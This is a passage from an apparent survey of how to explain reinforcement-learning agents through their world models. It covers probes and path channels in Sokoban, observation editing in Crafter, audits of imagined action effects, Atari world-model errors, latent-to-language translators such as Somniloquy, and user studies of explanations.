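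A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that the probes were largely unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels across the network's three layers. Each channel has one number per square, and they found that 59 channels directly represent routes, such as "a box on this square will go right". They call these path channels. One plausible reason the rotation problem didn't mix these features together is that this network, like Dreamer's, gates each entry of its memory separately.

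To test what the channels do, the researchers erased the information that selected channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

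Editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% with the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the figure rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The researchers' highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that hold the agent's next action. But those channels are almost the network's output, so saying that the agent moved left because its move-left channel was active explains very little. A high causal score is therefore a poor guide to how useful an explanation is.

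The weights between the path channels contain part of an implicit world model. If a box on one square is due to go right, the weights activate the "right" channel on the next square, where the box would end up. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

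The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the network extends routes only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer route. Without these details, an observer would naturally say that the agent takes the shorter route to save points, since it loses 0.1 points for every step in Sokoban. That penalty presumably favoured this mechanism during training, but the path channels don't represent it, and the agent doesn't appear to weigh it when choosing a route.

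It is unclear how far the method extends beyond Sokoban. DRC's hidden state is laid out like the board, which makes plans unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different Sokoban network, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Changing the observation instead

A researcher can also study an implicit world model by changing what the agent observes and recording how its outputs respond. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) applies this method to a model-free agent trained on Crafter for 10 billion steps. The agent has no memory, and its observation is a list of symbols for the nearby terrain, its inventory and its health. Naderi and colleagues changed selected items in an observation while keeping the rest fixed,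 and recorded the critic's estimate of future reward. Before each test, they wrote down which version of the situation should have the highest value if the critic had learned the rule being tested.

| Change | Expected ordering | Situations tested | Ordering met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.67% |
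| Plant ripe or unripe | Ripe higher | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Water nearby or not, at high or low health and thirst | Water adds most when health and water reserves are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |

Guessing would produce the diamond ordering 25% of the time and the plant ordering 50% of the time. The diamond result is more informative because having the pickaxe raised the value, even though the critic generally gives lower values when the agent carries more items. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late observations, the late inventory lowered the value in both settings in 89% of cases. The agent earns each achievement's reward only once, so a full inventory is a sign that it has already collected most of the rewards.

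Whether these results demonstrate a world model is debatable. The critic could pass the diamond test by associating "diamond plus pickaxe" with reward, without predicting what will happen to either. The researchers also took the diamond and plant situations from moments just before the agent collected the item, so the tests show little about distant goals. And, as Yau and colleagues pointed out, a value doesn't show which outcome it is based on.

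The study did explain why the agent ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. After it had collected most of the achievements, it had little left to gain. It lost 0.1 points when its health fell, and regaining that health later earned slightly less because of discounting. Lava ended the episode without a penalty. Just before entering it, the agent was short of food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's estimate of future reward was negative in 71.8%.

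Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, and the behaviour disappeared. This is strong evidence that the incentive was responsible, but weaker evidence about the critic, whose estimates shaped the policy during training but don't choose the actions during play. The new agent also collected diamonds and ate plants more often, though part of that gain might come from its learning-rate schedule. After 10 billion steps, the new agent had finished lowering its learning rate, while the original was only a tenth of the way through its own schedule.

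Explaining and correcting this behaviour did not require inspecting the network's latent state. A careful reader of the reward rules might even have predicted it. Changing the observation is therefore a serious alternative to using latent features, and it often takes less work.

The approach suited this agent especially well because an agent without memory can respond only to its current observation. If an agent remembers a locked door, changing the current image leaves that memory intact. A researcher would have to replay the episode with the door open, which requires a simulator and a good guess about which past event mattered. In Sokoban, even a full replay would show only that the agent walks in a circle before pushing the box. Taufeeque and colleagues had to read the hidden state to find out that the agent's plan was still changing during the walk.

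## What if the world model is wrong, or the policy does not rely on it?

Suppose a robot turns back because its world model predicts that the door ahead is locked, when the door is actually open. "It expected the door to be locked" correctly explains the robot's behaviour, but "the door was locked" would mislead anyone who needs to get through. Mistaken expectations should be included in an explanation of the agent but left out of an explanation of the environment.

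Philosophers make the same distinction about people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad does something pointless because of his false beliefs, which explain his action without justifying it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) apply a similar distinction to machine learning in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One standard method of scoring features gave body mass index no importance because the model didn't use it, while another gave it some importance because it correlates with features the model did use. The second score may be informative about health, but changing a person's recorded body mass index would not change the model's prediction.

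A wrong world model can correctly explain an agent's behavior if the agent acts on it. For example, the blackjack player studied by Yau and colleagues stopped drawing cards because it overestimated its risk of going bust. For agents with explicit world models, researchers have to find out both where the model is wrong and whether the error affects the agent's actions.

### An audit of imagined effects

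A model can represent the present correctly and still be wrong about what an action would change. In August 2026, Vakalis published an audit that separates these two abilities. It has three gates:

1. A probe can read the chosen quantity from the model's encoding of a real situation.
2. A probe can read the real effect of an action from the model's encoding of the real outcome.
3. The effect that the model imagines for the same action matches the real one.

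Vakalis draws no conclusion from the third gate if a model fails either of the first two, because the problem could be in the probe or the encoding.

The main test used Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and three checkpoints (saved networks) of LeWorldModel. The quantity tested was the speed of the robot's torso after five steps. Vakalis used 48 groups of test situations to fix the probes and pass marks, then scored each checkpoint on 96 other groups. Each group had three starting points and six variations in the motor commands. The table gives the R² values from this test and two others.

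| Task and model | Current quantity | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 3 LeWorldModel checkpoints | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, 5 PreJEPA models | passed | about 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, 3 LeWorldModel runs | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287, 0.367 |

All three Cheetah checkpoints passed the first two gates, but their imagined effects were less accurate than a prediction of no effect. An R² of −3.36 means the squared error is about 4.4 times that of the baseline, and −6.33 means about 7.3 times.

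The probe explained only 13–20% of the variance in the real effects. This inaccuracy can't account for the drop to −3 or below, because Vakalis used the same probe for the real and imagined outcomes. But the probe was trained on real states, so it could have been less accurate on imagined ones.

### Rotation with excess gain

Vakalis describes the Cheetah failure as "rotation with excess gain". The overall imagined change in the latent features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.89 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). But the part that represents speed was nearly perpendicular to the real effect and 1.7–2.6 times too large.

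Because speed is a single number, "perpendicular" has to describe a list of effects across several actions. Suppose the robot can push with its front or back leg, and the latent state has one entry for posture and one for speed:

| Action | Posture change, real | Posture change, imagined | Speed change, real | Speed change, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push with front leg | 4 | 4 | +1 | +2 |
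| Push with back leg | 4 | 4 | −1 | +2 |

Over both actions, the real and imagined changes have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so a general comparison would rate this model highly. The real speed effects are (1, −1) and the imagined ones are (2, 2). Their inner product is 1 × 2 + (−1) × 2 = 0, so they are perpendicular, and the imagined list is twice as long. If the gain is *g* and the effects are exactly perpendicular, then, compared with predicting no effect,

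$$R^2 = 1 - (1 + g^2) = -g^2,$$

which is −4 here. Gains of 1.7 to 2.6 would give values from −2.9 to −6.8, close to the range that Vakalis measured.

An agent that planned with this model might push with its back leg to speed up, but would slow down instead. "It expected the push to make it faster" would explain that choice.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors, because it only compares the model's prediction with what followed the action the agent actually took. A planner has to compare several actions, most of which it will not take. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that prediction error on recorded data does not reveal a failure at this comparison. Suppose a robot is running at speed 5, and one action would raise its speed to 5.1 while another would lower it to 4.9. A model that always predicts 5 is only about 2% out, yet it predicts the same result for both actions. *Action-Consequence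 Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes this kind of weakness in image-based models to "visual inertia", meaning that they predict the future from regularities in the data and respond only weakly to the action. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that ranking models by ordinary prediction error gave a different order from ranking them by success in planning.

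The severe failure occurred in only some cases. None of the five PreJEPA models, which predict the features of a pretrained image network, showed it on Cheetah. Their imagined effects shrank towards zero instead. On Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, only one of the three LeWorldModel runs failed severely. In all 11 cases the imagined outcome was less accurate than a reading of the real outcome, but the same would be true of almost any imperfect forecast. The audit also measures only what a model would supply to a planner, and Vakalis did not test whether the errors changed an agent's choices.

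Disagreement between models was sometimes a useful guide to error here, although it was a poor one in Dreamer's long rollouts. Among the PreJEPA models, its rank correlation with prediction error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. Vakalis then combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, which improved the ranking of errors for PreJEPA but made it slightly worse for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

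### Accurate rewards and inaccurate movements

A model can also predict reward well while predicting other quantities poorly. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, using a simpler measure of each model's error in predicting task quantities over the planning horizon. The agent's return fell as this error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while reward prediction error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the highest error on task quantities and its return collapsed.

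With five models, a rank correlation of −0.90 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A random order would give a correlation of −0.90 or lower 5 times in 120. The five models also share a training recipe, and the result comes from one task, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A probe might show that the robot leans forward in an imagined future, but TD-MPC2's planner scores futures only by predicted reward and value. To check whether the lean affected the choice, a researcher could edit the lean in that future and see whether the planner ranks the futures differently.

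Vakalis's DreamerV3 experiment concerns a different gap, between what the model computes and what the policy receives. At all four checkpoints, the probe could read the current task quantity from the posterior logits (the numbers that define the posterior) but not from *z* or *h*. Neither combining *h* and *z* nor using the most likely code helped.

Sampling loses information. If one option in the code has a probability of 0.55 in one situation and 0.95 in another, it is the most likely option both times, and a single sample will often be the same too. Using up to 1,024 samples still did not match using the logits. But Dreamer's policy receives *h* and one sample of *z*, so an explanation based on the logits could include information that never reached the policy. The policy may still have the quantity in a form this probe could not decode.

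### Weak models behind strong Atari agents

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues examined the world models of five agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, STORM, TWISTER (which resembles STORM) and Simulus (which predicts image tokens). They trained each agent on Pong, froze its world model, and let a separate policy, trained on the real game, play inside it.

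All five models produced visible errors. The ball vanished in DreamerV3 and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND. TWISTER generated impossible contacts between ball and paddle, Simulus reversed the ball's direction for no reason, and STORM failed to respond properly to the player's actions. These are examples, and the same error could occur in several models. When the agents' own policies played instead, the generated games looked consistent. The models therefore seem most reliable for the moves their own agents usually make. That is a problem for an explanation such as "it moved up because moving down would have lost the point", which depends on the model's prediction for a move the agent did not make.

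Lu and colleagues next trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it on the real game. They also trained the original agents for 50% longer than usual, either updating the world model throughout or freezing it when training would normally end. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in frozen model | Longer training, model updated | Longer training, model frozen |
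|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

Every new policy did much worse than the original agent, although DreamerV3 was not strong at Pong to begin with. The pattern held across 26 Atari games. The new policies scored lower in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. (The researchers left out DIAMOND because of the cost.)

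To explain how the original agents score so well, Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model provides extra practice close to what the agent is already doing. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the model, the next batch of real games can correct it. A new policy trained in a frozen model gets no such correction. The freezing experiment supports this account for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and less strongly for TWISTER. Simulus did no worse with a frozen model. Freezing the model at the usual end of training did not affect STORM, but freezing it halfway through lowered STORM's score to −7.2. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

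Another possible reason is that each new image corrects DreamerV3's latent state during a real game, so errors in its forecasts have little time to build up. A model that loses the ball after 50 imagined steps may still track it well from one real image to the next. A probe for the ball's current position could therefore be accurate even if the model's long forecasts are wrong.

Learning to predict can help an agent even when the predictions are wrong. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports that text-based agents kept much of their improvement on household tasks when researchers trained them to predict mismatched observations. A performance gain from training a world model is therefore weak evidence that the agent relies on the model's predictions.

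Lu and colleagues also tried to repair the models by adding a loss for errors in the part of the image containing the ball. In a separate test on fixed data, new policies trained inside the repaired DIAMOND model averaged −1.0, compared with −9.6 without the repair. Four of the five models improved, which suggests that ordinary training had neglected the ball. But the researchers chose the strength of the extra loss using the same test scores, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

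### Planning while acting and training in imagination

We can make different claims about imagined futures in an explanation depending on when the agent uses them. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares two approaches. In decision-time planning, the agent runs its model to choose its next action. In background planning, it uses the model to improve its policy, then acts without running the model forward.

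| Agent | Role of the world model during action | Claim that evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Predicts and scores candidate futures | "It chose left because it predicted more reward there" |
| DreamerV3 | Supplies the latent state to the policy | "It went left because its latent state encoded a locked door on the right" |
| DIAMOND | None | "Training on imagined games made it favour the left" |

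For TD-MPC2, most of the evidence is available at the moment of choice. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, give the score for an imagined future of *H* steps:

$$\hat J = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(z_k, a_k) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, \pi(z_H))$$

The sum adds up the predicted rewards, and the last term estimates the reward after the horizon. A developer could record these scores and compare the best plan that starts by going left with the best plan that starts by going right. If the difference comes from the predicted rewards, the developer can point to the step where they diverge. If it comes from the last term, the developer faces the problem Yau and colleagues describe, that a single value does not show which outcomes the agent expects. And because the agent replans after every action, it may never carry out the rest of a plan.

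Planning makes more difference in some tasks than in others. Goh and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 with its planner and with only its policy network. Without the planner, the average return on one set of control tasks fell from 820 to 560, and the success rate on a set of tasks with simulated muscles fell from 40% to 18%. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rate hardly changed, from 84% to 82%. The planner may still have influenced the robot arm's actions, since the two versions could have succeeded by different routes. Comparing the actions they choose in the same situations would test this directly.

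Fast-TD-MPC plans only when the latent state looks unfamiliar. Otherwise, a small network imitates the planner. At one setting, it matched the full planner on the first set of tasks (823 against 820) in less than half the time per step. The explanation "it foresaw a collision" could then be true of an action the planner chose and false of an identical action the network chose. Explaining this agent would require a record of which component chose each action.

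MuZero also plans when it acts, but its choices combine the model's predictions with the habits of a policy network. Its search repeatedly picks the action *a* that maximises

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where *N* counts how often the search has already tried an action, *c* is a weight and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy network's preference. The agent then favours the actions that the search tried most. Suppose the model predicts the same value for left and right, but the policy network prefers left by 0.9 to 0.1. After 98 trials, the search will have tried left 89 times and right 9 times. The agent would probably go left, and "it predicted a better outcome on the left" would be false.

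This mixture partly protects MuZero from errors in its model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model was less accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. Without the policy network's guidance and the value network's estimates, searching with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning outperformed the policy network in Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The paper also cites an earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues, in which planning during evaluation added little in most domains.

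DreamerV3 does not search when it acts, so errors in its world model can affect an action in two ways. The latent state may wrongly encode a door as locked, which can change the action immediately, and a latent edit can test whether it does. The model may also wrongly forecast what lies beyond the door, but that forecast can affect the action only through earlier training. Running the finished model from the current state would not show this effect, because the model changed during training and may have made different forecasts earlier. A developer would need saved copies of the earlier models or of their imagined rollouts. The strongest test would be to correct the suspected error, retrain the agent, and see whether the behaviour disappears, preferably over several training runs.

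## How would explanations change, and do people understand the agent better?

Suppose the agent in the two-corridor example gets the readings "left, left, right". These support a 0.8 chance that the adversary is on the left, so an agent that reasons correctly goes right. An agent that wrongly puts the chance at 0.4 goes left. An operator could explain either turn by the latest reading, the agent's belief or its imagined rollouts.

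| Basis of the explanation | Sound agent, goes right | Mistaken agent, goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | None, because the rule predicts a left turn | "The last reading was 'right'" |
| Belief | "It gave 'left' a chance of 0.8" | "It gave 'left' a chance of 0.4, but its readings supported 0.8" |
| Imagined rollouts | "Its model predicted capture in 80% of futures on the left and 20% on the right" | "Its model predicted capture in 40% of futures on the left and 60% on the right" |

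A decision tree that can test only the latest reading would learn that the agent avoids the corridor the sensor last indicated. If the sound agent always takes three readings before moving, this rule predicts its choice with a probability of

$$1 - \tfrac13\,(1 - 0.8^3 - 0.2^3) = 0.84 .$$

The rule fails only when the last reading contradicts the other two, as it does here. The rule correctly predicts the mistaken agent's turn but makes it look sensible, which hides the mistake.

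The rollouts add expected consequences to the explanation, but these add little here because the agent gets caught whenever it enters the adversary's corridor. If the right corridor were so long that the agent almost always ran out of time in it, a sound agent might go left despite its belief, and only the predicted outcomes would explain the choice. This kind of explanation would suit TD-MPC2, which plans while acting, but not Dreamer.

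Acharya and colleagues' strategy trees explain an action by the conditions that held before it. With a world model, an explanation could cite what the agent believed and what it expected to happen. Operators may need both. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) considers users who ask why an agent with partial observations didn't take a different route, and argues that a good answer has to present the agent's initial belief as well as the expected transitions and observations. For example, an operator who has seen only the last reading would struggle to understand "It would probably have been caught on the left" without knowing that initial belief.

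Explanations could also identify the agent's mistakes, as people already do when they explain each other's behavior. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's choice of where to eat, sometimes by saying that it didn't know a doughnut shop was open or that it wrongly believed a noodle shop was open.

World models make plenty of mistakes that an explanation could report. In one test, Wen and colleagues ran a model on the actions from a real Crafter episode. Lava appeared in the real images from the second step but never in the imagined ones. The rollout's trust score, which falls as the model's uncertainty accumulates, was 0.16 at the sixth step, compared with a median of 0.42 for rollouts that started in calm scenes. If an agent planned with such a rollout and walked into the lava, "its model predicted no lava there" would explain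 the accident better than any list of what was on the screen.

### Comparing two predicted futures

Researchers were explaining actions by their expected consequences before Acharya and colleagues made their conjecture. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from a user's question, such as why the agent didn't go right until it hit a wall and then go up. They turn the suggestion into a second policy by raising the values of the suggested actions. They then simulate both policies and translate the simulated states and outcomes into concepts that someone has chosen in advance, such as "next to a trap". The explanation lists the consequences found only on the agent's own path:

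$$\text{Path}(s, \pi_{\text{agent}}) \setminus \text{Path}(s, \pi_{\text{user}})$$

In a pilot survey, 82 people looked at example explanations and tended to prefer those about the agent's whole policy to those about a single action. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped people understand the agent. If the agent has no world model of its own, the method can use a separately trained simulator. The explanations then describe the consequences the simulator predicts, which may differ from those the agent has learned to expect.

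Yau and colleagues avoid this problem by using the expectations the agent builds up during training. They subtract the belief map of the second-best action from that of the best one, which shows where the agent expects to go more often because of its choice. But both methods describe the future using states or concepts that people can already interpret, and people can't interpret Dreamer's latent states.

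### Somniloquy: from latent plans to sentences

*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) introduces Somniloquy, a method that trains a translator alongside DreamerV3. The name means sleep talking and refers to Dreamer's imagined rollouts, its "dreams".

The translator, a transformer, learns from replayed experience. For each stretch of an episode, a set of hand-written rules called the narrator turns the simulator's true states into a description. The translator receives the latent states for the same stretch and learns to produce the same words. After training, the translator needs only the latent states.

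To test it, Barker and Leonetti had the model imagine a 16-step plan and translated the imagined latent states. They then carried out the plan in the environment, and the narrator described what happened. They compared the two descriptions using BLEU-4, a standard measure from machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the narrator's text, and *B* lowers the score of translations that are too short. A perfect match scores 1.

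Scores in Crafter were high throughout training. They were lower and more variable in AI2-THOR, a simulated home with realistic graphics, where the agent earned rewards for picking up different kitchen objects. Crafter normally generates a new world for each episode, but the researchers kept the same world throughout each training run to remove this randomness. The translator therefore described places the agent had visited many times.

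BLEU can also give a high score to a sentence with one crucial error. "The agent went to the left corridor and met the adversary" scores 0.70 against the same sentence with "right" in place of "left". Barker and Leonetti found only small differences when they tried other common translation measures, but those measures may have the same weakness.

In a third environment, teleporters sent the agent to one of several places at random. A single plan can't predict the destination, so the researchers translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and counted how often each destination appeared. They compared these frequencies with the true probabilities using the total variation distance:

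$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

If a teleporter has two equally likely exits and 18 of the 30 translations mention the first, the distance is 0.1. Even a perfect model and translator would give an average distance of about 0.07, because 30 samples rarely split exactly in half. Barker and Leonetti describe the match in their experiment as somewhat accurate, and don't know whether the remaining error came from the model or the translator.

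They also tested what happens if the translation loss can change the world model. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{world}} + 10\,\mathcal L_{\text{trans}} .$$

In the alternative version, the translator learns from the latent states but can't alter them. Both versions translated about equally well. Letting translation shape the latent states made no significant difference to the agent's return in Crafter. In AI2-THOR it seemed to make returns higher and steadier, and with the teleporters it made them steadier, though each result comes from only five training runs. An operator who wants to explain an existing agent would need the version that doesn't alter the latent states.

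A separate experiment gives better evidence that the sentences match the environment. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model on random behaviour in a small grid, froze it, and trained new policies inside it to reach a named object, such as a red key. A policy earned its reward when the translation of its imagined states first mentioned reaching the object. After 100 updates, the policies reached all four chosen objects in every test in the real environment. The translator must therefore have identified the objects in imagined states well enough to train policies that worked in the real environment.

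### When a translation is wrong

If Somniloquy predicts that the agent will pick up a cup and the agent picks up nothing, the world model may have made a wrong prediction or the translator may have mistranslated a correct one. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their evaluation can't distinguish these cases. This is a serious problem for explanation, because a translator that accurately reports the model's wrong prediction gets a low score.

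Training creates a similar problem because the narrator describes the true states. If the latent state regularly encodes an object in the wrong place, the translator can learn to correct the error instead of reporting it. Probes can do this too, but the translator is a transformer, so it can learn far more complex corrections than a linear probe.

The translator is also limited to the narrator's words, and it learns to mention only what the narrator mentions. It would never report a locked door two corridors back unless someone had written a rule for doors that are out of sight. Somniloquy therefore makes known features easier to communicate but doesn't discover new ones.

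Barker and Leonetti distinguish a translation, which describes what an agent plans and expects, from an explanation of why it acts. They hope translations will provide a basis for such explanations. A next step would be to test whether an edit to the agent's latent representation that changes the translation also changes the agent's action.

### Describing the predictions of a frozen Dreamer model

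*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) translates the latent states of a trained DreamerV3 model into text using Llama 3.2, a large model that normally takes images and text. Instead of image features, Llama receives predicted latent states through an added linear layer. Wu and colleagues trained this layer and fine-tuned Llama on descriptions they wrote by hand, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".

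The researchers tested the descriptions on a real robot arm that picked up cups and bags of chips. They judged the correctness of each description themselves.

| What the language model received | Fine-tuned on the descriptions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states | Yes | 0.82 |
| Latent states computed from what then happened | Yes | 0.85 |
| Current images and planned actions only | Yes | 0.37 |
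| Images decoded from predicted latent states | No | 0.35 |
| Real images of what then happened | No | 0.52 |

The first two rows help with the problem Barker and Leonetti left open. 18% of the descriptions were wrong with predicted latent states, and 15% were still wrong with latent states computed from the real outcome, which contain no forecasting error. Most of the errors therefore probably came from the encoding or the translation, not the forecast. Barker and Leonetti could make the same comparison for Somniloquy.

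The third row shows that the world model's predictions were useful, since the same language model with the same training did much worse without them. The last two rows are less informative about whether latent states are better than images, because they come from a different model, GPT-4o, which was not trained on the descriptions. A fair test would fine-tune a model on the decoded images.

Unlike Somniloquy's translations, these descriptions help decide what the robot does. A separate policy, trained to imitate human demonstrations, proposes 100 action plans, which the system reduces to six. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and the language model describes the outcomes and picks the plan that best suits the task. The robot can normally hold a cup by its handle, but in one test Wu and colleagues specified that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to choose a grip on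 the rim. It succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for a version that chose plans from the latent states without first describing them.

The explanation "It chose this plan because its model predicted a grip on the rim" therefore refers to information the system used to choose. It doesn't explain why the policy proposed those six plans or how the language model weighed them. The descriptions also mostly concern visible details, such as where the gripper touches the cup, because that is what the researchers wrote about.

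### What the world should have looked like

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) gives a user who expected a different action a picture of what the situation should have looked like for the agent to take it. In the paper's opening example, a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because of its colour. Someone who learned this could change the pallet without retraining the robot.

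DreamerV3's ordinary model can predict what would have followed the action the user wanted. To work back from that outcome to a suitable starting point, Singh and colleagues train a reverse world model on the same experience with the order of events reversed. It learns which states tend to precede a given outcome and action. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;P(s_t) ,$$

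where π is how often the agent took the action in that state during training, and *P*(*s*) is how common the state was. The reverse model therefore favours states in which the agent used to take the action, but it also favours states that were simply common. A direct check would be to give the generated state to the policy and see whether it chooses the action.

This check matters because a generated picture can look right but misrepresent the agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a user study of pictures meant to show what changes to a scene would make a Pacman agent act differently. The researchers worried that an earlier method's pictures might mislead people, because the agent often wouldn't have acted differently in the scenes shown.

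Singh and colleagues tested their pictures on 70 people who were not AI experts. Each person watched four videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. In each video, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked something. Everyone also saw four snapshots from the episode. A randomly chosen group of 37 saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the agent "expected", while the other 33 saw no generated pictures. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions to identify what had changed, so a random guess would be right 6% of the time.

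| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% | 11.9 |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% | 12.8 |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% | 4.4 |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% | 7.0 |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% | 5.1 |

The differences are large and statistically significant in every scenario. People given pictures also reported less mental effort and more satisfaction, and took about the same time. They reported more trust in the agent too, but this may not be an improvement, because they had just watched it fail four times.

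The comparison shows that the pictures helped, but not that a world model was needed to make them. Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted the agents to one fixed layout, so that small changes would make them fail. A saved image of the same spot from training might therefore have worked as well. Participants could also find the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures, without learning anything about the policy. In a better test, participants would predict how the agent would respond to a new change, or rearrange the kitchen so that the agent succeeds.

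The explanation showed participants images decoded from the latent state rather than the latent features, and they had to work out for themselves which difference mattered. Such an explanation couldn't include a fact that no image shows, like a locked door elsewhere.

### Feeling informed and being informed

User studies are fairly rare in this field. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study. Most studies that test understanding ask people to predict what the agent will do next, as *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did with 81 participants.

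Towers and colleagues instead asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained model-free agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Participants' rating of their own understanding (1 to 5) |
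|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the image that influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two explanations about the future did best, which gives some support to explaining actions by their expected consequences. The support is limited because a video contains much more information than a sentence about one action, whether or not it shows the future. Also, people who saw the expected rewards did well mainly on one goal, losing a life. They identified it 50.5% of the time because it was the only goal with negative rewards, and averaged about 30% on the other three.

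People judged their own understanding poorly. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although it barely helped them. In the 48 cases where they were "very confident" after reading that description, they were right only 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with similar designs, including *GANterfactual-RL*, also found that people were highly confident but performed poorly. Satisfaction ratings like those in Singh and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works, and the accuracy figures deserve much more weight.

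Fluent language may make this problem worse. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) tested a language model's explanations of two simulated rescue workers. An agent might clear rubble as soon as it found some, or explore every room first. In some situations, its next move fitted both strategies. When the language model received only examples of an exploring agent's observations and actions, it identified the strategy in none of 20 such situations. It assumed that the agent would clear the rubble at once, which was plausible but false. When it received the relevant rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, it identified the strategy in 18 of the 20.

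When agents followed a fixed route and ignored the victims, the language model predicted more than half of their next moves from examples of past behaviour, but never identified the reason for a move. Asking people to predict an agent's next action could also fail to test whether they understand the agent, since they might learn the pattern without learning the reason for it.

Barker and Leonetti, like Wu and colleagues, base sentences on the agent's or model's internal states, and these results support that choice. They also show that a simple rule built from observed features can be enough to correct a language model's assumptions.

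### The closest comparison of beliefs and observations

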